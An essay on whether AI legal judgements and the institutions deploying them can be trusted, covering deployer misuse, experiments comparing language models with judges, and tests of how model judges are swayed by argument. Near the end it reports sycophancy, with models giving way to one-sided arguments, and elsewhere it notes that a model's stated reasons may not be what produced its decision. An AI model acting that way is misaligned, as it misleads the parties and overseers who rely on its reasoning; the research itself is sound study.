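# Trusting AI with Legal Judgement and Trusting the Institutions That Use It

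## The two questions: is the system reliable, and will it be used as promised?

Courts, arbitration bodies and government agencies have begun to use artificial intelligence for work that judges and officials used to do, such as drafting rulings, proposing arbitration awards, scoring defendants' risk of reoffending, and advising agencies on what a statute requires. Each of these outputs is a legal judgement, meaning a conclusion about what the law requires in a given case. Whether people should trust such judgements depends partly on how well the system works and partly on how the institution running it behaves.

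A tenant moves out of a flat after six years, and the landlord keeps her $1,800 deposit to pay for repainting and a scratched floor. She complains to the city's housing tribunal. The tribunal has a long backlog, so it drafts its decisions with a language model, a program that produces text from written instructions. The tribunal says on its website that staff tested the model on several hundred old cases, that the instructions favour neither side, and that a tribunal member reads every file before signing. The draft in her case lets the landlord keep $1,500. The member signs it, and the tenant receives four well-written pages explaining why she lost.

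She could accept this more easily if she knew how reliable the system is, meaning how often, and under what conditions, it reaches legally acceptable conclusions for acceptable reasons. She would also need to know whether the tribunal used it as promised, meaning whether it ran the system it had tested, for the stated purpose and with the stated safeguards. The supplier might have swapped in a cheaper model after the test. Or an administrator, tired of complaints from landlords, might have added a line to the prompt (the written instructions given to the model) telling it to prefer the party with better paperwork, who is nearly always the landlord. In either case, the published test results would still be accurate, but they would describe a different system from the one that decided her case.

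The alternative to an AI system is a human tribunal, which has faults of its own. JUSTICE (2025), a British law reform charity, lists court backlogs and the difficulty of getting trustworthy legal advice among the problems that already undermine confidence in the rule of law. *Man and machine* (2026), a survey of studies of judges and algorithms, reports that human judges also struggle to stay consistent from case to case. It also explains why the two are hard to compare fairly. Experiments that give judge and algorithm identical information leave out much of what a judge would notice in a courtroom. Studies of real courts keep that information, but researchers then struggle to isolate what they want to compare. Any single figure for "human error" therefore deserves some suspicion.

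### Relying on a tool, trusting an agent

Philosophers usually distinguish trust from reliance. Someone who relies on a lift predicts from its record that it will work and feels disappointed when it stops, while someone who trusts a friend with a secret expects something of the friend and feels betrayed if the friend tells. Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, builds on this contrast, arguing that trust involves confidence that someone will do a thing, belief that they are competent to do it, vulnerability if they don't, and the possibility of betrayal. It also involves believing that they act out of goodwill or because they recognise an obligation. Ryan borrows the case of a sexist employer who treats the women on his staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. The women can rely on him, but they have no grounds to trust him. Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*,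 similarly describe trust as reliance plus an "extra factor" such as goodwill, commitment or responsibility.

The trust people feel can differ from the trust they have good reason to feel. Durán and Pozzi give the example of Zholia Alemi, who practised as a psychiatrist for over 20 years without any medical qualification. Her patients very likely trusted her, though she did not deserve it. Opinion surveys measure the trust people feel. In *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026), a study of public opinion, one respondent would never rely on AI in a legal dispute, while another would use it to find overlooked points but warned against relying on it blindly. Both attitudes are reasonable enough as general policies, but neither is evidence about the housing tribunal's system.

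Justified trust rests on evidence of that kind. *I hope we don't do to trust what advertising has done* (2026) adopts a definition on which an entity is trustworthy only if enough evidence exists to support the claim that it is. This is a demanding standard for an institution, because even a scrupulous tribunal would leave the tenant with no justification for trusting it if it showed nobody how it used its model.

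People can have good evidence that a system is reliable without understanding how it works. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, point out that people take paracetamol with confidence although researchers still do not fully know how it works. Clinical trials and the reputation of the regulator that reviews them both support that confidence. If the public came to believe that the US Food and Drug Administration had no interest in protecting patients, its approval would no longer reassure them, whatever the trials had found. So even trust in a well-tested drug depends in good part on trust in an institution.

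### Competence and alignment

*Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* (Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, 2024), by six researchers at Google and Google DeepMind, gives the fullest account of how these pieces fit together. It discusses personal assistants and argues that users need to be able to trust both the assistant and its developer. Each must be competent, meaning able to do what the user expects, and aligned, meaning that it acts in line with the user's values and interests. An assistant that books holidays skilfully but steers its user towards airlines that have paid for this is competent but misaligned, and the fault lies with the company that designed it that way.

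The scheme needs adjusting to fit a tribunal. The tribunal, rather than the tenant, is the user of the system, and the tenant cannot choose a different provider. Alignment cannot mean serving the interests of the people affected, because landlord and tenant want opposite things. But both can demand that the system and the people who configure it follow the law faithfully. The developer also shares its role in the scheme with the deployer, which is the court, agency, company or arbitration body that uses the system and answers for it. Manzini and colleagues see a difficulty in this division, because the company that built the underlying model controls it but cannot foresee every use, while the deployer knows the use but may have no access to the model. Each can blame the other when something goes wrong.

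They ask for evidence at three levels. At the system level, developers should test the system before release, study how people interact with it, and keep monitoring it afterwards. Choosing the right test is a problem for legal work. In a 2023 position paper, Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan objected to treating a model's pass in the bar exam as a sign that it was becoming as capable as a lawyer, since a lawyer's job is not to answer bar exam questions. They wanted evaluations that reflect real use. For the housing tribunal, that would mean testing the system on messy files, with missing receipts and submissions from tenants who write badly.

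Manzini and colleagues want organisations to make claims precise enough to be proved false. "We have used the following prompt, word for word, since 3 March" meets this requirement, while "We are committed to fairness" is too vague. They also recommend that organisations publish documentation of appropriate and inappropriate uses, and have internal testing teams independent of the people who build the product.

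Regulators, auditors and professional bodies have to back this up from outside because organisations have interests of their own. Manzini and colleagues mention the Volkswagen emissions scandal as a betrayal of customers' trust. Software in the company's diesel cars detected laboratory tests and cut emissions only while they were under way. The laboratory measured those emissions correctly, but the cars emitted more on the road, and better instruments would not have revealed this.

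With enough evidence of these kinds, a person needs less trust. A patient who knows nothing about the character of a hospital's doctors can still have confidence in them because licences, professional norms and laws govern their work. The tenant is in a similar position towards the tribunal. Manzini and colleagues concede that the evidence can signal trustworthiness but never prove it, and they leave open how much evaluation is enough. This is a serious gap for a court, which would know what evidence to collect but not when it had enough to use a system in cases that affect someone's home or liberty.

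### Whether a machine can be trusted at all

Ryan would object to talk of trusting the tribunal's model in any sense. A model feels no goodwill towards the tenant, and nobody can sensibly hold it responsible, so Ryan considers it a category error to call the model trustworthy. Ryan also thinks this error does harm by drawing attention away from the people who built the system and chose to use it.

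Some philosophers argue that people can trust AI, not merely rely on it. *Keep Trusting* proposes that trust in AI and trust between people share a core but are distinct, so trust in AI need not depend on motives as trust between people does. Manzini and colleagues suggest that people can trust a system in a derived sense, through its makers, and add that AI is often too unpredictable for mere reliance to describe the relationship. The appeal to makers concedes most of Ryan's objection, because the trust then rests on people. Unpredictability seems more a reason for caution about relying on a system than a reason to call the relationship trust.

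Little is lost by accepting the objection. Ryan discusses the auction site eBay, whose users rely on the software to process their payments and trust the company to deal with fraud. The same distinction applies to the tribunal. It can be enough to ask whether the model is reliable, without asking what it wants. Trust in the strict sense applies to the deployer, which made promises about how it would use the model and can keep or break them.

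But institutions may not have motives either. *Public Trust, Institutional Legitimacy, and the Use of Algorithms in Criminal Justice* addresses this worry as raised by the social scientists Karen Cook, Russell Hardin and Margaret Levi, who deny that citizens can reasonably trust institutions whose members they do not know. The paper responds by appealing to an institution's design instead of its motives. On this account, an institution is trustworthy if it is competent, if its procedures and incentives exist to make its officials act as the public counts on them to act, and if it gives people adequate reason to believe both. Readers who object to the word can call this "quasi-trustworthiness" without affecting the argument.

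The paper's main illustration is the Rampart scandal in the Los Angeles Police Department, which implicated as many as 70 officers in crimes that included stealing cocaine from evidence lockers and selling it. The department's own inquiry blamed inadequate supervision. According to the paper, that weakness would have made the department less trustworthy even if no officer had exploited it. Likewise, if any administrator at the housing tribunal can edit the prompt without leaving a record, the tenant has a legitimate complaint even before anyone shows that an administrator has done so.

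### How much the institution hands over

Institutions can delegate legal judgement to AI to different degrees. At the low end, a judge uses AI to find cases or summarise a file. Next, the system writes a draft for a judge who works through the dispute and makes the decision. Further along, the system reaches the decision and a human signs it. At the far end, no human takes part. The R Street Institute's *Due Processing* reports that in January 2026 the California Senate passed SB 574, which would bar judges from delegating their decision-making authority to AI.

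The two middle degrees are hard to tell apart from outside. In both, a person reviews the output, may change it, and takes formal responsibility for it. The value of that review depends on the reviewer's time and information, and on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *Man and machine* notes that judges may also systematically distrust good recommendations. A tribunal that promises to use AI for drafting help can drift into signing machine decisions simply because its caseload grew. This can happen without anyone intending it, and the signature on the decisions looks the same as before.

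The Dutch tax authority's use of an algorithm shows that human review can mean little when the reviewers have almost nothing to check. For most of the 2010s, the authority used a self-learning algorithm to flag possible fraud in claims for childcare benefits. Civil servants reviewed the flagged claims, but Cofone recounts in *Public Institutions Can't Outsource Their Reasoning* that they received no information about why the system had given a family its score. By the end of the affair, more than 26,000 families had been wrongly accused.

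### Rules, standards and correct answers

Measuring a system's reliability requires knowing the right answers, and legal questions do not always have one. Lawyers distinguish rules, which fix the answer in advance, as a speed limit does, from standards such as "reasonable care", which leave it to judgement. Suppose the tenant's city requires landlords to send a list of deductions within 30 days and forbids them to charge for ordinary wear and tear. A list sent on day 33 is late. But two careful judges could disagree about whether six years of scratches on a wooden floor are ordinary wear, without either making a mistake.

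Rules can also be less fixed than they look. Babic and colleagues give the example of the US Clean Water Act, which covers "navigable waters", and ask whether the phrase includes wetlands. A judge might consider whether wetlands connect to rivers, whether boats have ever used them, or what the drafters intended. Each argument can be more or less persuasive, so applying the rule is not like checking a date.

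A tester can therefore count errors on the 30-day deadline, at least where the parties agree on the dates. For wear and tear, the tester needs a substitute for the right answer, such as agreement with past decisions, the verdict of an expert panel or survival on appeal. All of these have defects; agreement with past decisions, for example, rewards a system for repeating earlier judges' mistakes. The same difficulty affects experiments that give language models and federal judges the same cases. It is also why reliability is better defined as "legally acceptable conclusions for acceptable reasons" than as "correct answers".

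Standards create a second problem, which concerns honesty more than measurement. Babic and colleagues observe that an appeal court reviews the reasons a trial judge gave, not what really moved the judge. They apply this model to AI, arguing that people can accept a decision supported by good reasons without knowing how the system reached it. This check works fairly well on a careless system, since bad decisions often come with bad reasons, but poorly against a deployer who deliberately biases the system. When there are good reasons on both sides of every dispute over a scratched floor, a system instructed to favour landlords in close cases will produce decisions that each survive appeal. The bias appears only when someone compares hundreds of them. Babic and colleagues allow that an appeal court would care about evidence that a judge took a bribe. A biased prompt is similar, and the court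 can act on it only if somebody reveals it.

### Accountability

In a legal setting, accountability means that someone has to explain the decision and face consequences if they acted wrongly, and that the decision can be corrected. Definitions in the technical literature often include only the explanation. *Four Conditions for Building Trusted AI Systems*, from the engineers' professional body IEEE, defines accountability as providing an unambiguous rationale for every decision. That definition is too weak now that a rationale is so easy to produce. *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (Pasquale, 2025) addresses the problem of official reasons when chatbots can simulate reasoning. The tenant cannot tell by reading her four pages whether they are such a simulation.

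Correction depends on contestability, an affected person's practical ability to learn of a decision, see the reasons for it and have it reversed. Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, argues that explanations alone do not provide this. A person who is told that her risk score was 0.73 knows what the decision was based on, but she cannot verify the score, test what would have changed it, or produce evidence against it. For that she needs the underlying material, which for the tenant would include the prompt, the model version and the draft as it stood before the member signed. If she cannot examine these herself, an auditor with access to the evidence and no stake in the result can do so for her.

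Only people and institutions can face consequences. Lyria Bennett Moses, a law professor quoted in the University of New South Wales publication *AI Insider*, describes the rule of law as the idea that the judge could in principle be on trial too. Jailing an AI system would be meaningless. Bennett Moses concludes that even if a machine's decisions looked perfect, there would still be a problem of process. This may not rule out every use of AI in judging, since a human who signs a decision remains liable to the law. But it does mean that some identifiable person or body must carry the liability, and the more an institution delegates, the less natural it is for any one official to feel that the decision was theirs.

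### A worked example

Some illustrative arithmetic shows how much depends on use as advertised. Suppose that a system errs in 2% of cases when the deployer uses it as tested, and in 30% when the deployer misuses it. Human judges err in 8%. These numbers are invented. If the deployer misuses the system in a share *m* of cases, its overall error rate is:

(1 − *m*) × 2% + *m* × 30%

This simplifies to 2% + 28% × *m*, which reaches the human rate of 8% when *m* is 6/28, or about 21%. The system makes fewer errors than the judges only if misuse stays below that share. Even a system that never erred when used as tested would lose its advantage once misuse passed about 27% of cases (8/30). Eliminating the last 2% of errors would therefore raise the threshold by only about five percentage points.

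The calculation flatters the system, because it counts all errors alike. Honest errors fall on both sides. Errors from misuse lean towards whatever the deployer, or whoever has influence over it, wants. Take 10,000 deposit disputes with 10% misuse, and suppose that every error from misuse hurts a tenant while all other errors, human and machine, split evenly:

| | Human judges | System, 10% misuse |
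|---|---|---|
| Errors against tenants | 400 | 390 |
| Errors against landlords | 400 | 90 |
| All errors | 800 | 480 |

The total falls by 40%, which a tribunal could truthfully call a great improvement, but nearly all of the benefit goes to landlords. For tenants, the break-even point is about 10% misuse (3/29), half the share implied by the overall figure.

The calculation also treats *m* as a known quantity. A tribunal can measure the 2% by testing the system, but testing can't measure how often somebody will later depart from the tested set-up, and a deployer that does so deliberately has a strong reason to hide it. In *The Levels of Trust*, Goldhaber imagines an adviser that gives the true answer 99% of the time and a biased one in the remaining 1%, at important moments. An auditor who drew 100 of its answers at random would have a 37% chance of drawing no biased ones. Even if the sample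 did contain a biased answer, the auditor would still have to recognise it among a hundred plausible ones.

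## Language models and federal judges decide the same cases

The 2% and 8% in that calculation are illustrative. To find real error rates, researchers have to give the same cases to a machine and to human judges. Eric Posner and Shivam Saran of the University of Chicago Law School have done this twice, giving language models the materials from experiments that other researchers had already run on US federal judges. Their first paper was *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025). In the second, *Silicon Formalism*, they scored OpenAI's GPT-5 as legally correct in 100% of cases and the judges in 52%. Whether those scores mean that AI judges are far more reliable depends on what the judges and the model had to decide, and on who marked the answers.

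### A war-crimes appeal

The first experiment reuses a case from *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2016). Spamann and Klöhn gave 31 federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal from the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, the United Nations court for crimes committed in the Balkan wars of the 1990s. The appeal was real, with small modifications, and the briefs focused on one easily understood issue of law. Each judge upheld or reversed the conviction and wrote short reasons.

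The researchers varied the precedent and the defendant in the case file. The precedent, an earlier ruling on the same issue, leaned slightly towards the defendant in some files and slightly against him in others. The two fictitious defendants differed in nationality, biography and attitude, according to MindBlog's *Decision-making* (2017), and one was more sympathetic than the other. This 2 × 2 design produced four versions of the case, and each judge saw only one. If judges decide by law alone, their decisions should depend on the precedent but not on the defendant's personality.

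The precedent had no detectable effect, while the rates at which judges upheld the conviction differed by 45 percentage points between the two defendants. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more. In their written reasons, the judges discussed the precedent and policy but never mentioned the defendant's characteristics. However, only about 15 judges decided each defendant's case, so the 45-point gap amounts to roughly seven people, and Spamann and Klöhn called for replication before anyone drew strong policy conclusions.

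Spamann and Klöhn also gave the case to 91 students at elite US law schools (*Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, 2024). The students' decisions followed the precedent rather than sympathy, and they worked through the documents differently from the judges.

GPT-4o, the OpenAI model in Posner and Saran's first experiment, decided much as the students had. Precedent strongly affected its decisions, but sympathy did not. Posner and Saran then rewrote the prompt to make the model behave more like a judge. They asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and explicitly told it to consider sympathy, but neither change worked. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, a summary that Posner and Saran had another language model draft and then edited themselves, says that GPT-4o would acknowledge the sympathetic facts and dismiss them as legally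 irrelevant. Posner and Saran call this formalism, which means applying the legal materials strictly and considering nothing else. Legal realists hold that judges also respond to fairness, sympathy and consequences, whatever they write in their opinions.

This experiment measures which parts of a case file affect the decision, and it has no correct answers to score decisions against. A careful judge may reasonably find that other arguments outweigh a weak precedent, so a model that consistently follows one has not necessarily decided more cases correctly. A stronger precedent might have influenced the judges too. When 48 Chinese judges decided a version of the same appeal, those given a precedent strongly favouring the defendant reversed the conviction 60% of the time, much more often than the others.

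### A car accident in Kansas or Nebraska

The second experiment does have an answer key, because the question is which of two states' laws applies. Suppose that two Nebraskans collide in Kansas and one sues the other in a third state. A Wyoming court would apply Kansas law, because Wyoming follows an old rule called *lex loci delicti*, under which the law of the place of the accident governs. South Dakota courts instead use a standard, applying the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. That is often the state where both drivers live, in this case Nebraska.

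Klerman and Spamann (2024), in *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a case of this kind. The eight versions of the case varied in whether the court sat in Wyoming or South Dakota, whether the accident happened in Kansas and both parties lived in Nebraska or the reverse, and whether the plaintiff or the defendant was more sympathetic. The choice of law affected how much the plaintiff could recover, because one state capped damages.

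The judges followed the law about 77% of the time under Wyoming's rule and less than half the time under South Dakota's standard. Klerman and Spamann concluded that they had at best weak evidence that the law mattered, or that the rule constrained judges more than the standard did. This time sympathy had no detectable effect. Still, many judges awarded full compensation even where the law seemed to require the cap, as Klerman and Spamann noted in a 2021 version of the paper. In their summary, which Lutzi (2023) posted on the blog *Conflict of Laws*, they reported some bias towards plaintiffs under both the rule and the standard. They were also surprised that judges who should have applied the modern standard tended to apply the old rule. In *Bias in Choice of Law*, Klerman found some sign of a similar lean towards plaintiffs in a database of real vehicle-accident cases.

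GPT-5 made no errors under either the rule or the standard. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also followed the law in every version, though some other models that Posner and Saran tested did not.

The judges could have scored 52% without guessing, although choosing at random between the two possible answers would give about the same result. A judge who thinks injured people should recover in full might always choose the law of the state without a cap. By design, that state's law is correct in half of the versions, so she would score about 50% even though her decisions were neither random nor careless.

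The 52% is also hard to reconcile with Klerman and Spamann's figures. If half the judges scored 77%, the other half must have scored about 27% for the average to be 52%. A 50-point gap would have been strong evidence that rules constrain judges more than standards do, which Klerman and Spamann did not find. Presumably the two papers classify some decisions differently, such as those where a judge did not make clear which law applied. If so, the human score depends partly on how the researchers treated unclear answers.

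### The answer key

Posner and Saran adopted Klerman and Spamann's definition of an error as a departure from the law. This is reasonable under Wyoming's rule, because the case file records where the cars collided. South Dakota's standard requires the judge to weigh several connections, and how it applies to a case like this one is not entirely settled. A judge who gave more weight to the place of the accident than the researchers did may have used the discretion the standard allows, a possibility Posner and Saran acknowledge. For the South Dakota versions, then, a score of 100% means that GPT-5 always agreed with the scholars who wrote the key.

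*Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) raises a similar objection to judges using language models to interpret contracts and statutes. The article distinguishes a "reliability gap", which is about whether a method gives consistent and reproducible results, from an "epistemic gap", which is about whether it measures what its users think it measures. It finds the proponents' experimental results brittle and often arbitrary. GPT-5's perfect score helps with the reliability gap because it is good evidence of consistency on one narrow question. It does little about the epistemic gap, because agreement with an answer key is only as good a measure of legal correctness as the key itself.

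Supporters of AI judging can answer by excluding the South Dakota versions. Under Wyoming's clear rule, the judges still departed from the law about 23% of the time. If about 30 judges decided those versions, the true rate could plausibly be between 10% and 42%. Even 10% is high for a question that depends on where an accident happened, and it would be hard to attribute that rate to the subtlety of the law.

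The judges' unusual working conditions better explain some of these errors. In Norton and Rapoport's *Cyber-U*, a column in a bankruptcy journal, Cynthia Norton, chief judge of a federal bankruptcy court in Missouri, says that before deciding a case she reads the briefs, does her own research and discusses the issues with her law clerks. A judge alone at a computer for 50 minutes has no clerk to point out that Wyoming still uses the old rule. The experiment therefore compares GPT-5 with judges who lack much of their usual support. A fairer comparison would give the judge clerks and a week to think, though this would cost far more per case.

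For some standards, researchers could replace the scholars' key with public opinion. *The Silicon Reasonable Person* (Arbel 2025) examines whether models can predict what ordinary people consider reasonable. Public opinion makes sense as a key for questions like whether a driver took reasonable care, where the law itself refers to an ordinary person. It would not help with South Dakota's choice-of-law standard, about which ordinary people have no opinion.

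### Is sympathy an error?

The key may be right, and the judges may depart from it on purpose. Posner and Saran suggest that this apparent weakness may be a strength, because human judges can set a rule aside when following it would produce a bad moral or social outcome. They also argue that because GPT-4o decided nearly as the law students did, it must be a worse judge than the professionals unless students are better judges than professionals. Posner asked "Would you want law students to be judges?" when he returned to the comparison in a public lecture at the University of Chicago in April 2026.

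This argument is too quick, because experienced judges can be better than students overall and still be worse at ignoring a defendant's nationality, one of the differences between the two defendants in the war-crimes case. Anyone defending the judges' response as wise has to say which of those differences justified a different verdict. The reasons the judges gave cannot settle this because they don't mention the defendant.

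The car-accident experiment supports the defence even less, because the judges showed no sympathy effect. They favoured plaintiffs whether or not the plaintiff was the likeable party. Perhaps they thought caps on damages were unjust. That is a respectable opinion, but the state that enacted the cap had decided otherwise, and a defendant could reasonably complain if a judge ignored the cap without saying so.

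Judges can resist a bad rule openly. Norton says that if the law compels her to create a bad precedent, she will "hold [her] nose and do it", but she might add a footnote saying that she dislikes the result, or urge the higher court to reconsider. Bankruptcy judges also have a limited power to "do equity", meaning to adjust the outcome for fairness where the law permits. The losing party can appeal against an open use of this power much more easily than against sympathy that the judge leaves out of the judgment.

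*Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) provides the best evidence for the critics of machine formalism. It compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments covering about 50,000 decisions. The models largely ignored justice when prompted to follow the law and disregarded the legal rules when prompted to decide by justice, while the human participants balanced the two. Prompting the models to consider sympathy, or to predict what a judge would do, made them somewhat less formalist, but they remained far more rigid than people.

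At the housing tribunal, this would give a lot of power to whoever writes the prompt. Suppose the tenant missed a deadline for objecting to the deductions because she was in hospital. A model told to apply the law might automatically rule against her, and the same model told to do justice might ignore the deadline. A tribunal member would probably take a middle course, for example by considering whether she could have asked a relative to write.

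Supporters can reasonably reply that a legislature could write exceptions to certain deadlines into the law and have the tribunal publish the instruction that applies them. Parties would then know in advance how much mercy to expect, which they can't know when it depends on the judge's temperament. This works only for exceptions that someone can foresee, and only if the tribunal actually runs the published instruction. Posner and Saran doubt that there are many cases in which strict application of the rules is desirable and human emotion would get in the way.

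Posner does not think that the experiments make a case for replacing judges. His lecture, as University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports it, named three obstacles:

1. A model gives plausible legal reasons, but these may not be what produced its decision.
2. Human judges belong to a complex institution, with hierarchies of courts and pressures from politics and society, which would be hard to replicate.
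3. Models learn from the "official story" in published opinions, which may differ from how judges really decide.

The first obstacle applies to people as well. In the war-crimes experiment, the judges wrote about a precedent that had no detectable effect on them and did not mention the defendant, who did affect them. The second concerns the system around the decision, and neither experiment tested it. Posner expects judges to rely on AI increasingly behind the scenes, sometimes without admitting it. For a close case, he prefers a person: "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it." The third obstacle is more specific to machines and could explain why GPT-4o resembled the students, who also know judging mainly from what judges have written.

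### How much judges disagree

An imperfect model can still improve on a court whose results depend on which judge hears the case. Evidence on this is scarce, partly because judges are hard to recruit for studies. *The Judge Variable* (2025) says that judges tend to take offence at the suggestion that their rulings are inconsistent.

In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers*, 123 retired judges sentenced the offenders in two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. The researchers gave the same cases to GPT, Gemini and Claude, using several styles of prompt. The judges' sentences varied significantly more than the models' did. Because there was no correct sentence to compare against, the researchers measured accuracy against the judges' average. This is a reasonable substitute, but it favors models whose sentences are close to that average, and it can't show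 whether judges as a group were too harsh or too lenient.

The largest of these experiments, *Judges in the Lab* (Spamann et al., 2021), gave the war-crimes appeal to 299 judges in Argentina, Brazil, China, France, Germany, India and the United States. It also asked them to set a prison sentence after showing them a short, medium or long one as an "anchor" that might pull their own figure towards it. The effect of precedent was barely detectable, and the researchers estimated that it was smaller than the effects of the anchor and of the defendant's legally irrelevant attributes. Judges from common-law countries, where precedent is supposed to bind, did not differ in this from judges in civil-law countries, where legal codes come first.

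Holste and Spamann (2023) reviewed the field in *Experimental Investigations of Judicial Decision-Making* and found few experiments that directly test the effect of law on judges. In those few, the effect is "puzzlingly weak". But Holste and Spamann warn against attributing all the remaining variation to bias, since some of it may come from the law itself, as when two judges read an ambiguous statute differently in good faith. The experiments therefore show that judges disagree a great deal, but not how much of the disagreement is error.

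A tenant has a fair complaint if she loses only because her file reached one tribunal member and not another. A single model deciding every case would remove much of this luck, but it would also remove a safeguard. Suppose one of the tribunal's 20 members misreads a 30-day deadline as 30 working days. About one case in 20 is at risk, and the other members' decisions make the mistake easy to spot. If the model misreads the deadline, every case is at risk and there are no correct decisions to compare them with.

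Different models agree with each other less than each agrees with itself. *The AIs Philosophy of Contract* asked five AI systems a classic question from contract law, whether someone should break a contract for a more profitable deal if they can fully compensate the other side. GPT-5 recommended breaking it 100% of the time, Gemini Pro 71.3% and Claude Opus 4.1 3.9%. A question about what someone should do leaves more room for values than a question about which state's law applies, so these results probably exaggerate the disagreement to expect in routine rulings. Still, a tribunal that switched to a cheaper supplier could change its decisions drastically, even if every model was perfectly consistent.

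### What a perfect score proves

If a system errs with probability *p* in each case, and the cases are independent, its chance of getting through *n* cases without an error is:

(1 − *p*)^*n*

A system that errs in 10% of cases would still have about a 4% chance of deciding 30 in a row correctly. To find the highest error rate that remains plausible after a perfect score, statisticians commonly set this chance at 5%. If *p* is the error rate and *n* is the number of cases, taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*, and we can be 95% confident that the true error rate is no higher than that.

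| Cases decided without an error | Upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% |
| 61 | about 5% |
| 300 | about 1% |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% |

A tribunal that wants to show an error rate below 1 in 1,000 therefore needs about 3,000 cases without a mistake. A perfect score on 61 cases is compatible with an error rate of either 5% or 0.1%. If the tribunal hears 10,000 deposit disputes a year, the first rate means 500 wrong decisions and the second means 10.

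A system does not need an error rate as low as 1 in 1,000 to do better than human judges. If judges really misapply a clear rule 23% of the time, even 30 representative cases without an error would be good evidence that the system does better. This is the most favourable way to read GPT-5's result, but it assumes that the cases tested were representative, which is open to question.

The car-accident experiment contains eight versions of one case. Since sympathy is legally irrelevant, they present only four distinct legal problems, and all four concern the same choice between Kansas and Nebraska. Posner and Saran could run each version a thousand times and learn a great deal about whether GPT-5 gives the same answer to the same file. They would learn almost nothing about its error rate in custody disputes or tax appeals. Even if the eight versions were independent cases from a court's ordinary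 work, a perfect score would leave an error rate of up to about 31% plausible. (The 3/*n* shortcut is too rough for such a small number.)

GPT-5's training data may also have included a description of the accident and the correct answers, because Klerman and Spamann's paper was in circulation by January 2021. Researchers can avoid this problem by writing new cases or using files that have never been public.

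To test the model properly, the housing tribunal would first draw a random sample of its own closed files and have experts settle the answers before seeing the model's. At an hour per file, 3,000 files would take one expert more than a year and a half. A city that decides thousands of disputes could afford this, at least for questions like the 30-day deadline. But if two experts disagree about wear and tear on 5% of the scratched floors, the tribunal cannot use their answers to show that the model errs in fewer than 0.1% of cases, no matter how many floors it includes.

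The bound also applies only to the model and prompt tested, and to disputes like those in the sample. Landlords who learn that the tribunal uses a model may start writing submissions for it, adding arguments or invented authorities that none of the old files contained.

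## Tests of whether a model's legal judgement can be swayed

Landlords who start writing for a model will probably have another model do it. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) had language models argue both sides of real appeals before other language models acting as judges, and measured how often the better advocate won.

Suttle and Lillis used 15 appeals, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. At least one of the original judges had dissented in each appeal, so competent lawyers could defend either result. Four models (GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) wrote 1,200 arguments in total, each up to 300 words long and supporting one side. In each trial, the judge model received a summary of the facts, the legal question and one argument per side, written by two different advocates and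 presented in random order. They ran about 24,000 trials on 20 judge set-ups, ranging from large commercial models to small ones that a court could run on its own computers.

### Why a judge should be open to argument

Courts have long required judges to hear both sides, and a hearing is pointless if the judge has already decided. Argument can also improve the decision. For example, a landlord might use a photograph of an unscratched floor to blame a tenant for scratches. If the tenant points out that the photograph was taken before the previous tenancy, a good judge will change their mind.

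But suppose two tenants have the same lease and the same scratches, and both make this point about the photograph. One has a nephew who writes well, and only she gets her deposit back. The judge has learned nothing more about the floor or the law from her version, so the result depends on the nephew's writing. Being persuadable becomes a defect when the advocate's skill decides the case, or when something legally irrelevant does, such as which side the judge read first. Suttle and Lillis do not say how persuadable a judge should be. They consider this a political question, since it depends on how a justice system ought to treat people who argue badly.

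### How much the advocate matters

Each advocate appeared on either side at random, so a judge who ignored the quality of advocacy would let each of them win about half the time. Suttle and Lillis measured the distance from half:

|*m*₁ − *m*₂| / 2*n*

Here *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two advocates' wins and *n* is the number of trials between them. An advocate who wins 75% of the time gives a score of 0.25. Averaged over all pairs of advocates, the judges scored between 0.08 and 0.20, so the stronger advocate typically won 58% to 70% of the time. Chance accounts for part of the lower figure. With about 100 trials per pair, a judge who tossed a coin would score about 0.04, because the formula counts deviations in either direction. In the most uneven pairing, usually GPT-5.1 against GPT-4o, the stronger advocate won between 63% and just over 90% of the time.

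These win rates make the effect look smaller than it is. If a share *f* of cases goes to the better advocate and the judge decides the rest on the merits, the better advocate wins all of the first group and, by chance, half of the second, for a win rate of *f* + (1 − *f*)/2. At a win rate of 67%, *f* is about a third, so swapping the advocates would change the winner in about one hard case in three.

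| Judge model | Stronger advocate wins (most uneven pairing) | Result changes when the arguments swap places | Gives way to a one-sided argument | The same, when also shown its own earlier answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 67% | 11% | 7% | 10% |
| GPT-5.1 | 72% | 17% | 17% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 18% | 11% | 55% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 (reasoning) | 87% | 24% | 74% | 46% |
| GPT-5 nano (minimal reasoning) | 63% | 58% | 82% | 77% |

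(The last three columns for Gemini are for version 3.1, because Google had withdrawn the earlier one.)

GPT-5 nano was swayed most often when given only one side's argument, although it seems the firmest judge in the first column. It probably couldn't tell strong arguments from weak ones, so the better advocate gained little when both sides argued. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was rarely swayed by a one-sided argument on its own, but it was swayed in more than half of trials when the argument came as a reply to its earlier answer. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, the tendency of models trained to be helpful to agree with the user. A tribunal member who discusses a draft with such a model could therefore sway it without realising.

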